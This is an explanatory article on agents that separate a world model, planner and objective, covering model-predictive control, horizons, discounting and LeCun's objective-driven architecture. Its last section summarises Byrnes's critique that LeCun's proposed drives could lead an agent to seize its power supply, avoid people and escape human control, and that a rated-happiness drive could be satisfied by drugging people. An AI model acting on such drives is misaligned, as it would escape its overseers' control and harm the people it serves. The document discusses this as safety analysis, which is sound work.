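# Agent architectures that separate a long-horizon world model from a short-horizon objective

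## World models, objectives and planners: the background

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents use three separate parts to make each choice. A *world model* predicts the state that would follow if the agent took a given action. An *objective* scores the predicted states. A *planner* searches over sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted states score best.

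Because the parts are separate, an engineer can replace one and keep the others. A robot that has learned how cups slide and tip can use that knowledge both to stack them and to clear the table. The parts can also cover different time spans. For example, a model might forecast events months away while the objective scores only the next few seconds. This combination interests people who work on AI safety because such an agent would know a great deal but would not consider distant outcomes when choosing what to do.

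### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical feedback, and from control engineering, where engineers developed many of the same ideas earlier under other names.

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In chess, it is roughly the position on the board. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in that state. The *transition function*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. At each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number to maximize. Control engineers usually use a *cost*, a number to minimize, and changing the sign converts one into the other.

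A *policy* is a function that maps a state directly to an action. A *value function* estimates the total reward still to come from a state if the agent follows a particular policy, so a state that pays nothing now can have a high value because of where it leads. (Some planners add such an estimate at the end of each simulated plan, as a *terminal value*.) A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that the total becomes

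$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the eleventh reward counts about 35% as much as the first, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the first counts.

A world model is a learned approximation of the transition function $P$. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines one as any estimate $\hat{P}$ whose error $|\hat{P} - P|$ stays below some bound $\epsilon$. Other researchers use the term more loosely for any internal representation of the environment. A planner needs a world model in the narrower sense because it has to compare the consequences of different actions.

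### One planning cycle, with numbers

A cart stands at position 0 on a straight track. Each move shifts it by −1, 0 or +1. The target is position 3, and each move incurs a penalty equal to the cart's distance from the target after the move. The planner simulates two moves ahead, so it compares nine sequences. For each sequence, the world model computes the positions by simple addition, and the objective sums the two penalties.

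| Moves | Predicted positions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1, 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| +1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| +1, −1 | 1, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 0, +1 | 0, 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| −1, −1 | −1, −2 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The other four cost between 6 and 8. The planner picks (+1, +1), but the cart executes only the first move, and the planner discards the second. The planner then plans again from position 1. The sequence (+1, +1) now leads to 2 and then 3, for a cost of 1 + 0 = 1. No sequence has a lower cost, so the cart moves to 2. From there, (+1, 0) has a cost of 0, and the cart moves to 3, where the best plan is to stay put.

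Engineers call this loop *model-predictive control*, or MPC. Discarding most of each plan lets the agent correct for its own mistakes. Suppose the wheels slip on the first move and the cart is still at 0. A controller that carried out all three planned moves without replanning would stop one position short. The replanning agent observes position 0 and plans again from there, so it can still reach the goal with a model that is only roughly right.

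No plan in the first cycle reaches the target, since two moves can take the cart no further than 2. The cart still arrives because the cost falls steadily as it approaches the target, so each short plan moves it in the right direction. If the cost were 0 at the target and 1 everywhere else, all nine sequences would tie at a total cost of 2, and the planner would have no basis for choosing among them.

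The cart has only nine possible action sequences when the planner looks two moves ahead, but about 3.5 billion at twenty moves, and a robot arm whose joints move continuously has infinitely many. Planners therefore sample. In the commonly used cross-entropy method, the planner draws many random sequences, keeps the best few, draws new ones near those, and repeats. Sampling can fail badly even when the world model and objective are perfect. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, gave such a planner an exact simulator and the true reward function, and set a simulated humanoid robot with 20 degrees of freedom to reach one target pose after another. The planner scored about 10, compared with about 730 for near-optimal control and 9 for random actions. On a simpler, ant-like body it scored 400 out of roughly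 650. They attributed the failure to the large action space, limited computation and finite horizon, and found that the planner needed a learned policy to suggest plausible actions before it could succeed.

### Learning without a model

*Model-free* reinforcement learning produces an agent that acts without a separate world model, objective or planner. The agent tries actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions followed by higher total reward more likely. For the cart, with the negative distance as reward, training would produce a small table: at 0 move +1, at 1 move +1, at 2 move +1, at 3 stay. The table contains no predictions or goals. The reward shapes the table during training but isn't used to choose the cart's moves afterward.

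If someone moves the target to −3, the planning agent needs only one new line in its cost function, and the same model and search now favour (−1, −1). The model-free learner's table is wrong almost everywhere, so the learner has to go back to trial and error. A designer can reduce this problem by giving the policy the goal as an extra input, provided training covered enough different goals. The policy needs less computation to act, since it uses one lookup or one pass through a network while the planner simulates thousands of futures. Byravan and colleagues describe the choice between the two as a trade-off between reusability and computation at the moment of acting.

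It would be a mistake to infer that a model-free agent knows nothing about how its environment works. Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently competent one must. Their agents pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and their success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$. To extract the agent's knowledge, one presents it with goals of the form "achieve either A or B", where A and B are incompatible. Its first action reveals which of them it is more likely to bring off, and enough of these choices pin down the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

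$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The policy of an agent that performs optimally on goals of up to 51 sub-goals is enough to estimate a transition probability of one half to within 0.1. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full. It shows that the policy contains this information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. So the distinction between model-based and model-free agents concerns where knowledge and goals are stored and whether they can be accessed separately, and it is a poor guide to how much an agent knows.

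### Training a world model by prediction alone

A world model can learn without a reward because the next observation is the right answer to each prediction. The training data are recordings of what an agent saw, what it did, and what it saw next. At each step the model predicts the next observation, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Failed attempts are useful too, because the model can learn as much about gravity from a dropped cup as from a caught one.

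Predicting every pixel of a camera image wastes effort on details that don't matter, so many recent models first compress each observation into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers, and predict the next latent state. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a simple example with 15 million parameters, small enough to train on one graphics processor in a few hours. An encoder turns the image at time $t$ into a latent state $z_t$, and a predictor takes $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ and outputs $\hat{z}_{t+1}$. The training loss is the squared distance between $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ and the encoder's latent state for the real next image.

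With this loss alone, the encoder can make prediction perfect but useless by mapping every image to the same point, a failure called collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a second term to the loss that pushes the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. Neither term refers to a task. The goal comes only after training, as an image of the desired outcome. The encoder turns this image into a latent state, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted final state is closest to it.

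Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the same approach to real robots. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict masked parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, with no labels for task or success. Given a photograph of the goal, the system controlled arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. It planned over a fixed number of steps, executed the first action and then replanned. It brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the desired position. For picking an object up and placing it elsewhere, the researchers supplied the task's long-range structure themselves, in the form of two intermediate goal images and a timetable for switching between them.

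A model trained in this way can serve many objectives because the transition function contains no information about which states are good. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this by flipping the sign of the cost. Without retraining, an agent that had planned to reach a given state instead planned to stay away from it. They also compared one planning method with five model-free methods on simulated navigation tasks. Given plentiful good data, the planner reached its goal in about 80% of trials and the model-free methods in 86% to 100%, but the planner did better than the others when the maze layouts differed from those in training.

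More recent results on robot manipulation favour planning more strongly. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on video and actions alone. They then specified goals in ordinary sentences and scored each predicted future by how well it matched the sentence. Planning solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with previously unseen instructions. Ten *vision-language-action models*, which map camera images and an instruction directly to motor commands, averaged 22% after fine-tuning.

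A world model can be reused for a new task only if its training data cover the parts of the environment the task will visit and its latent state retains whatever the new objective refers to. For example, a model that has discarded colour can't help an agent find the red block. The latent state often lacks the necessary information when the model also learns to predict reward, because training then favours the features the original task needed. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, observe that the neural world models of current reinforcement learning are generally tied to their training task for similar reasons. They let the reward predictor read only a small symbolic part of the latent state, which allows new reward functions over the same symbols without further experience. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing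 VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, keep reward out of the world model and obtain it from a separate vision-language model. However, they use the two models to train a policy on imagined experience, so the resulting agent acts without a planner.

### From refineries to robots

Planning over a moving window, also called receding-horizon control, goes back to papers of the 1960s and proved practical in an oil refinery. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) reproduces the 1969 thesis proposal in which the chemical engineer Charles Cutler planned to predict a plant's response from measured coefficients and choose the control moves by a profit criterion, so model and objective were already distinct. Cutler got the chance to try it in 1973, when a strike kept him locked inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months with authority over the catalytic cracking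 unit. *Teaching model predictive control* recounts how the method spread over the following decades from chemical plants to power systems, robotics and aerospace. Machine learning made it possible to learn models instead of writing them by hand, and by 2006 researchers were flying a model helicopter using model predictive control with a learned model. From 2018, researchers working on latent world models trained policies inside futures simulated by the model, after which the policy could run alone. Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for a general agent architecture made planning at the moment of action central again, and the systems of Assran, Sobal and Maes descend from it.

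### The open question

The cart's model can forecast the position after a thousand moves as exactly as after two, but its objective counts only the next two. This separation is trivial for a cart but much less obvious for an agent whose model covers people, markets and its own operators. Training by reward alone would be an unreliable way to produce such an agent, since Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals for the next step without having learned the transition probabilities at all. A short-sighted agent's long-range knowledge has to come from somewhere else, such as the separate training on prediction described above, and designers have to keep the model and the objective apart on purpose. They will have reasons not to, because search is slow, long tasks call for long plans, modules often perform better when they train together, and a rival's agent may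 look further ahead. This leaves the questions of whether an agent can know much about the distant future yet choose only by the near future, and whether it would stay that way once built.

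## Prediction horizon, planning horizon and objective horizon

Engineers use "horizon" for three different lengths of time, so an agent can have a short horizon in one sense and a long one in another.

The *prediction horizon* is how many steps ahead the world model's forecasts stay accurate enough to use. To measure it, a researcher starts the model from a recorded state, feeds it the actions the agent took, and checks how soon the forecasts diverge from the recording. The *planning horizon*, written $H$, is how many steps the planner simulates before it chooses an action, and it is usually a setting in the code. The *objective horizon* is how far ahead an outcome can lie and still affect which plan the planner chooses. It is at most 50 steps if no change to what happens in the world after step 50 could alter the agent's current choice, even after the agent relearns whatever it learns from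 experience.

Learned models tend to have short prediction horizons because each forecast becomes the input to the next, so errors build up. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one form of this problem, in which the predicted latent states move closer together until the model can no longer distinguish different situations. It addresses this with equations from classical mechanics that neither squeeze nor stretch the set of predicted states. This cut the forecast error over the few steps its planner simulates to 45% of a strong earlier model's.

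Any of the three horizons can be long while another is short. The cart had an unlimited prediction horizon, but its planning and objective horizons were both two steps. If a planner simulates 50 steps with a model that is reliable for only ten, it ranks plans partly by the model's mistakes. If the objective counts only the first five steps, simulating the other 45 wastes computation. An agent with a poor model can still have a very long objective horizon, because it can learn from experience which states tend to end well. A cook similarly knows that a pan left on high heat means a burnt dinner without forecasting the temperature minute by minute.

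### How a plan gets its score

That last combination depends on the terminal value. A planner that simulates $H$ steps commonly gives each candidate plan the score

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H + \gamma^H V(s_H).$$

The first $H$ terms are the discounted rewards for the simulated steps. The state at the end of the simulation is $s_H$, and $V(s_H)$ estimates all the reward that will follow it.

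If $V$ is zero for every state, outcomes after step $H$ don't affect the score. A plan that ends safely and a plan that ends one step from a cliff get the same score if they earn the same rewards on the way. If $V$ instead comes from long-run returns, the score estimates the agent's total future reward, so a planner that simulates only three steps can still serve a long-run objective.

Designers add terminal values to get this effect. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) present an agent for simulated robots that plans this way. They point out that a planner without a terminal value finds only a temporally local optimum, which is unlikely to be the best long-run policy. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect of a terminal value in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has to steer around an obstacle, and the routes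 to the left and right look equally good as far as the planner can simulate. Beyond that point, the right-hand route has a puddle that would reduce the robot's reward. The planner goes left because the learned value of the right-hand route is lower.

Chess programs have long searched a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the final position with a crude heuristic. LeCun's proposed architecture uses a trainable critic for this evaluation instead.

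### Work or build

A small example shows how much the last term can matter. At each step, an agent can either work for a reward of 1 or build a tool. The tool takes two steps to build, during which the agent gets no reward, and afterwards work gives a reward of 2 per step. Rewards are not discounted.

| Plan | Total over three steps | Total over five steps | Three steps plus terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|
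| Work throughout | 3 | 5 | 3 + 16 = 19 |
| Build at once, then work | 2 | 6 | 2 + 20 = 22 |

With no terminal value, a three-step planner works and a five-step planner builds. At four steps the two plans tie.

In the last column, the planner still simulates three steps, but its terminal value is the most the agent could earn over the following ten. An agent that has already built the tool can earn 20 in those ten steps. An agent that has only worked can earn at most 16, by spending two steps building and then earning 2 in each of the other eight. The three-step planner therefore now builds first, which scores 2 + 20 = 22, while only working scores 3 + 16 = 19. Mixed plans also score less than 22. For example, working for one step and then building scores 1 + 20 = 21.

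The first and last columns have the same world model and planning horizon and differ only in the objective horizon, which is three steps in the first and thirteen in the last. A terminal value covering just the next two steps would be enough to change the choice from working to building. The scores would then be 3 + 2 = 5 for working and 2 + 4 = 6 for building, the same as the five-step planner's. When the terminal value is accurate, the choice is the same whether a future reward is simulated or estimated.

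### Discounting and hard cut-offs

Ten steps is an arbitrary limit for a terminal value, and most learned ones have no such limit. They estimate a discounted total over the whole future, so the discount factor determines how far they reach. The usual rule of thumb for this reach is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the sum of all the weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. A discount factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps, 0.99 gives 100, and 0.997 gives about 333.

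The rule is approximate because discounted weights shrink but never reach zero. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the steps after the hundredth still hold 37% of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) instead defines the effective horizon as the point by which half of the total weight has accumulated, which is 69 steps for the same $\gamma$.

A hard cut-off, by contrast, gives rewards full or partial weight up to some step and none after it. Suppose a reward of 1,000 lies 500 steps away. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for about 6.6, so it outweighs an immediate reward of 5. With a hard cut-off at 100 steps, it counts for nothing, however large it is. A discount factor therefore can't make an agent disregard the distant future entirely unless it is set to zero.

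The work-or-build agent shows the same leak on a small scale. If it discounts an endless future, working forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and building first is worth $2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, so it builds whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. At $\gamma = 0.75$, the rule of thumb puts its horizon at four steps and the agent builds, but with a hard cut-off at four steps it would be indifferent.

### Sliding windows and fixed deadlines

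A hard cut-off can move forward as time passes or stay at a fixed time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, define both by the weight an agent at time $k$ gives a reward at time $t$. A *sliding window* of length $H$ gives weight 1 if $t - k < H$ and 0 otherwise, so the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead. A *fixed deadline* $m$ gives weight 1 if $t < m$ and 0 otherwise, for every $k$. MPC without a terminal value uses a sliding window.

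A sliding window and a fixed deadline lead to quite different behaviour. With a sliding window of three steps, the work-or-build agent never builds. After 1,000 steps it has earned 1,000, when it could have earned 1,996. With a deadline 20 steps away, it builds immediately, since that earns 36 instead of 20. Its objective horizon then shrinks as the deadline approaches, and if it had no tool with three steps left, it would work rather than build.

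A sliding window can also make an agent abandon its plans. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single prize, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent with a two-step window plans to wait one step and take 2/3. At the second step, its window includes the 3/4 available at the third, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. An agent with a deadline at the tenth step follows its original plan and takes 10/11 at that step, and an agent that discounts at $\gamma = 0.9$ also follows its original plan and takes 3/4 at the third step.

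Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as time passes. Among schemes whose weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting (weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on) is the only one that meets this condition. A deadline also meets it, but a sliding window doesn't, because a date just outside the window has weight 0 today and weight 1 tomorrow. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adopts a fixed lifetime for this reason. The drawback of a deadline is that someone has to choose it in advance, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* observes that people often decide how long to run an agent by looking at how well it performs.

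*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) explains why a sliding-window agent would defeat the purpose of its window if it tried to avoid the problem by foreseeing its own changes of mind. What the agent does tomorrow depends on outcomes up to tomorrow's horizon, which lies one day beyond today's, and what it does the day after depends on outcomes one day further still. To predict all these choices, the agent would have to consider the distant future. A sliding window therefore keeps the objective horizon short only if the planner assumes it will carry out the later steps of its plan. Ordinary MPC planners assume this, although they discard those steps at the next cycle.

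### The horizons of four real systems

The published settings of four well-known systems show how these distinctions work out in practice.

TD-MPC2, an agent by Hansen and colleagues, has a planning horizon of three steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. At each step it samples 512 action sequences, refines them over at least six rounds, and scores them with the formula above, using a learned terminal value. It sets the discount factor so that $1/(1-\gamma)$ equals a fifth of the episode length, within limits of 20 and 200 steps. On a standard set of simulated bodies, with episodes of 500 steps, this gives $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reach of 100 steps. If the reward is steady, the three simulated steps contribute only 3% of a plan's score, and the terminal value contributes the rest.

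DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being told the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained its model on sequences of five steps. MuZero plans with a tree search that has no fixed depth. It runs 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari, and each simulation extends one branch. Where a branch ends, MuZero uses its learned value function to estimate the value of the position. Traditional versions of this search play on at random to get that estimate, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains. In board games, MuZero does not discount future rewards and its value function learns to predict the final result, so the objective horizon is the end of the game. In Atari, the discount factor is 0.997, so the objective horizon is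 about 333 steps.

MuZero's prediction horizon is harder to state, because its hidden states need not correspond to anything in the environment. Training requires only that they yield the right rewards, values and moves. In Go, searches with the learned model worked as well as searches with a perfect simulator, even when they were about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, longer searches soon stopped helping, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because the model was less accurate.

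DreamerV3 has the same long horizon but doesn't plan when it acts. It uses its world model only to train a policy, on imagined sequences of 15 steps (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). A critic estimates the reward that would follow each sequence, with a discount factor of 0.997. The world model can predict beyond 15 steps. Given five images from a maze or a walking robot and the actions that followed, it produced 45 more frames. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as a representative agent of its kind.

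A horizon measured in steps can mislead unless it is converted into time. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a designed curriculum, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The game runs at 20 steps per second, so the agent's discount horizon of 333 steps is about 17 seconds. The agent could still finish the task because rewards along a chain of 12 items lead up to the diamond, and because discounting leaves some weight on rewards more than 17 seconds away. For an agent that took one step per day, the same discount factor would give a horizon of 333 days.

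V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot system of Assran and colleagues, has a short objective. It scores a plan only by how close the plan's predicted end comes to the goal image. In the experiments for which they list the planner's settings, the planning horizon was a single action, which could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. In the scoring formula, the rewards are zero and $V$ is minus the distance to the goal. Like the cart's penalty, this $V$ gives some indication of how much remains to be done, but the system hasn't learned it from the results of past attempts. The score doesn't reflect an obstacle two moves ahead.

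This design works poorly in tasks where the right move doesn't bring the scene closer to the final image. To pick up a cup, the arm must first go to the cup, even if the destination lies the other way. The researchers got around this by supplying intermediate images. The planner planned toward the image of the grasped object for 4 steps, the image of the object near its destination for 10, and the final image for 4. The robot's own objective extended one step ahead in an 18-step task. Assran and colleagues say that doing without such images will require planning over longer horizons.

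| System | Evidence on prediction horizon | Planning horizon when acting | Objective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Trained on 3-step sequences | 3 steps | About 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| MuZero, board games | Trained on 5-step sequences; supports much deeper search in Go | Varies; 800 simulations per move | End of the game |
| MuZero, Atari | Trained on 5-step sequences | Varies; 50 simulations per move | About 333 steps |
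| DreamerV3 | Produces 45-frame video forecasts | None; 15 imagined steps in training only | About 333 steps |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Trained on 4-second clips, with 2-step forecasts | 1 step | 1 step, toward an image that people supply |

When researchers call an agent such as TD-MPC2 a short-horizon planner, they are describing how far ahead it simulates. Its objective reaches more than thirty times as far. Combining a short planning horizon with a much longer objective is normal among current planners that learn from reward. *HaM-World* uses the same scoring formula, and *Amortising Trajectory Optimisation for Residual MPC via Implicit Contact Differentiation* (Layeghi, Corbères and colleagues, 2026) describes terminal values as an established way to shorten the search without giving up long-range information. Some planners do have short objectives, mainly those that pursue a goal image, but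 the planning horizon alone isn't enough to identify them.

Checking that the terminal value is zero is also not enough, because a planner's own score can be entirely short-sighted while the actions it starts from reflect how the whole task turns out. Layeghi and colleagues built a robot controller that works this way. They first optimized complete movements offline, over the full length of each task, and trained a policy to reproduce the resulting actions. When the robot acts, this policy proposes an action, and a planner looks a few steps ahead to make small corrections. With six-step planning, the policy raised success rates by 28 to 98 percentage points on three simulated machines.

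## LeCun's objective-driven architecture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design for a general-purpose agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent learns a world model largely by watching and then uses it for model-predictive control. LeCun called the text a position paper and wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere, so its main contribution is how it combines them. He later argued that such agents would be safe by design, because people would write the objective and the agent could do nothing except pursue it.

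### The six modules

The perception module estimates the current state from sensor readings. The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the states that a proposed series of actions would produce. The cost module assigns each real or predicted state a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's level of "discomfort". The actor proposes actions and searches for ones with lower predicted energy, and a short-term memory stores states with their energy values.

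The sixth module, the configurator, prepares the other five for the current task. If the task is to fasten a nut, for instance, it might direct perception to small metal parts and have the cost module measure how far the nut is from sitting on its screw. It also has to break long tasks into subgoals. LeCun left open how it would learn to do this and called the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal.

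He wants every module to be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output. The actor can then trace a plan's cost back through the world model and work out how to adjust each action to lower it. (Training could use the same calculation to alter the world model itself, which may weaken its separation from the objective.)

### Planning and reacting

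LeCun's planning mode, which he calls Mode-2, has seven steps. For a robot clearing a table, they would go like this:

1. Perception turns the camera image into a state $s[0]$, and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as reaching for a glass, gripping it and lifting it.
3. The world model predicts the states $s[1], \dots, s[T]$ that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the plan's total cost is $\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$.
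5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the robot repeats the simulation and scoring until it has a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and then starts again from a new image.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs for later training.

In the reactive mode, Mode-1, a policy maps the current state straight to an action, without simulating alternatives or comparing their costs. The cost module may still score the current state, and the world model may predict the next state and learn from its error, but neither affects the action. LeCun's agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time, but it can run several policies at once. The policies learn by copying the planner's choices. A safety term in the cost module can influence those choices, and therefore what the policies learn, but it can't stop a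 reactive action.

### Intrinsic cost and critic

The cost module has two halves, which the agent adds together:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s).$$

The hard-wired terms $IC_i$ make up the *intrinsic cost*, and each scores a state at a single instant. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low battery, which he compares to pain, fear and hunger. Other terms could lower the cost when the robot stands up, explores something new, spends time with people or sees them happy. He insists that learning must never change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

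The terms $TC_j$ make up the *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, the critic takes a past state $s_\tau$ from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded $\delta$ steps later, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2.$$

LeCun adds that a critic could predict a discounted sum of future costs, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so it can shift the agent's focus from one subgoal to another. LeCun would let it change the critic freely but advises against adjusting the intrinsic cost too much, because that could make the agent's basic drives hard to control.

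### Whether the objective is short

The intrinsic cost scores only the present instant, but the critic keeps this from limiting the agent to a short objective horizon. Suppose a robot with a low battery can keep working or take a detour to recharge. The detour costs 0.5, and an empty battery costs 1 per step. If the robot keeps working, the battery will run out at step 8. A planner that simulates three steps and uses only the intrinsic cost calculates a total of 0 for working and 0.5 for recharging, so the robot keeps working.

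Adding a critic that has learned to predict the intrinsic cost five steps later changes the robot's choice. At simulated step 3, the critic predicts the empty battery at step 8. Working now has a cost of 1 and recharging still has a cost of 0.5, so the robot recharges. The intrinsic cost and the planning horizon are the same as before, but the choice now depends on an outcome eight steps away.

A critic that predicts a discounted sum has no cut-off, and even a critic with a fixed five-step reach would not limit the objective horizon to eight steps. This second critic learns from what the robot actually did, and at step 4 the robot will choose again, counting costs up to step 12. That choice affects the robot's state at step 8, which the critic has to predict. Once the critic has learned from similar episodes, a change at step 12 could therefore alter what the robot does now. Costs beyond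 the window can influence a sliding-window agent in the same way if it predicts its own changes of plan.

LeCun intended the objective to be long-horizon. He writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimize intrinsic cost "over the long run", and he uses the critic to predict long-term outcomes without compute-intensive simulation. This resembles MuZero and TD-MPC2, whose planners also rely on a learned estimate of the future. An agent built without the critic would depart from LeCun's proposal, and its objective would extend no further than the simulated plan.

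### Guardrails inside the plan

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* observes that more than half of the 2022 paper concerns the world model. LeCun mentions safety guardrails in that paper only in passing. In his MIT talk *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) made them central. He divided the objective into a task cost, which measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail costs, which nobody can change and which score every predicted state along the way. For a trip from New York to Paris, the task cost would be the remaining distance to Paris. A lower-level planner would work on getting to the airport, with its own guardrails.

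LeCun contrasts this with the way developers make language models safe. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers fine-tune it on human judgments so that it is more likely to write acceptable answers. He argues that if each token has a probability $e$ of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

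With $e$ at 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500. LeCun's alternative is to plan a representation of the whole answer first, with guardrail costs for factuality, toxicity and style, and then turn it into words. He claims that this would make fine-tuning on human feedback unnecessary. The formula treats errors as independent and permanent, so it doesn't describe a model that corrects its mistakes. But the proposal to check a plan before acting doesn't depend on the formula.

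LeCun's claim became stronger over the following year. At MIT, he concluded that guardrails can make such systems safe. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he added "by construction" and asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He has since told Newsweek that people can give these systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*).

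An engineer can test a separate guardrail on its own and keep it when the task changes, which is much harder when fine-tuning has spread the restraint across a network's weights. The protection a guardrail gives depends on how the planner combines it with the task. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route that hits a table or a long one that avoids it. By the end of its plan, the short route would bring it to the goal, at a task cost of 0, and the long route would leave it 4 metres away, at a task cost of 4. If the planner adds the costs together and the guardrail cost of a collision is 3, the robot hits the table, because the short route's total is 3 and the long route's is 4.

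Raising the guardrail cost to 100 prevents that. But if the world model predicts only a 3% chance of collision and the planner averages over possible outcomes, the expected guardrail cost is 3 again and the robot takes the risk. A hard constraint would instead reject any plan whose risk exceeded a set limit, whatever the robot stood to gain. In his slides, LeCun describes guardrails as costs to minimize but also writes that the system "must satisfy" its objectives, so it isn't clear whether he means costs or hard constraints.

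Guardrails also cover only the states the planner simulates. A robot could complete a three-step plan without violating a guardrail, yet be rolling toward a staircase it will reach at step five. A critic could predict the fall if it had learned to estimate guardrail costs as well as the other costs. An engineer who removed the critic to shorten the objective's horizon would also lose that prediction.

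### Byrnes's objection

LeCun's case depends on people being able to write an intrinsic cost that produces good behaviour. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on this question, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how. He accepts much of LeCun's account of how such an agent would work and thinks a safe version may be possible, but argues that the drives in the 2022 paper would more likely produce an agent that tries to escape human control.

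He begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun suggests as parts of the intrinsic cost. If a low battery raises the intrinsic cost and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, the agent can lower its expected cost by gaining control of its own power supply. If damage raises the cost, the agent has a reason to avoid people who might damage it or fail to protect it. An agent with a curiosity drive has a reason to secure access to new experiences without asking permission. This is an instance of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek control, resources and survival because these are useful for almost any goal.

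Byrnes doubts that either of two easy fixes would work. The first is to delete the three drives, but he thinks the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that even a harmless goal, such as designing a better solar cell, raises the same problem. The second is to treat the agent well, as a good employer treats staff who also feel hunger and pain. He argues that kind treatment works on most people because they have other motives, such as friendship and respect for norms. An agent without those motives might cooperate only as long as doing so was useful to it.

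The agent would therefore need a prosocial drive, one that makes human welfare matter to it for its own sake. LeCun mentions such drives briefly, such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes tries to turn them into something an engineer could build. In his design, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The engineer trains a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freezes it and installs it in the intrinsic cost.

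An agent with this drive could score very well by strapping people into beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, delirious and grateful. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this kind is pretty likely and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise, though he doesn't claim that this particular outcome is certain.

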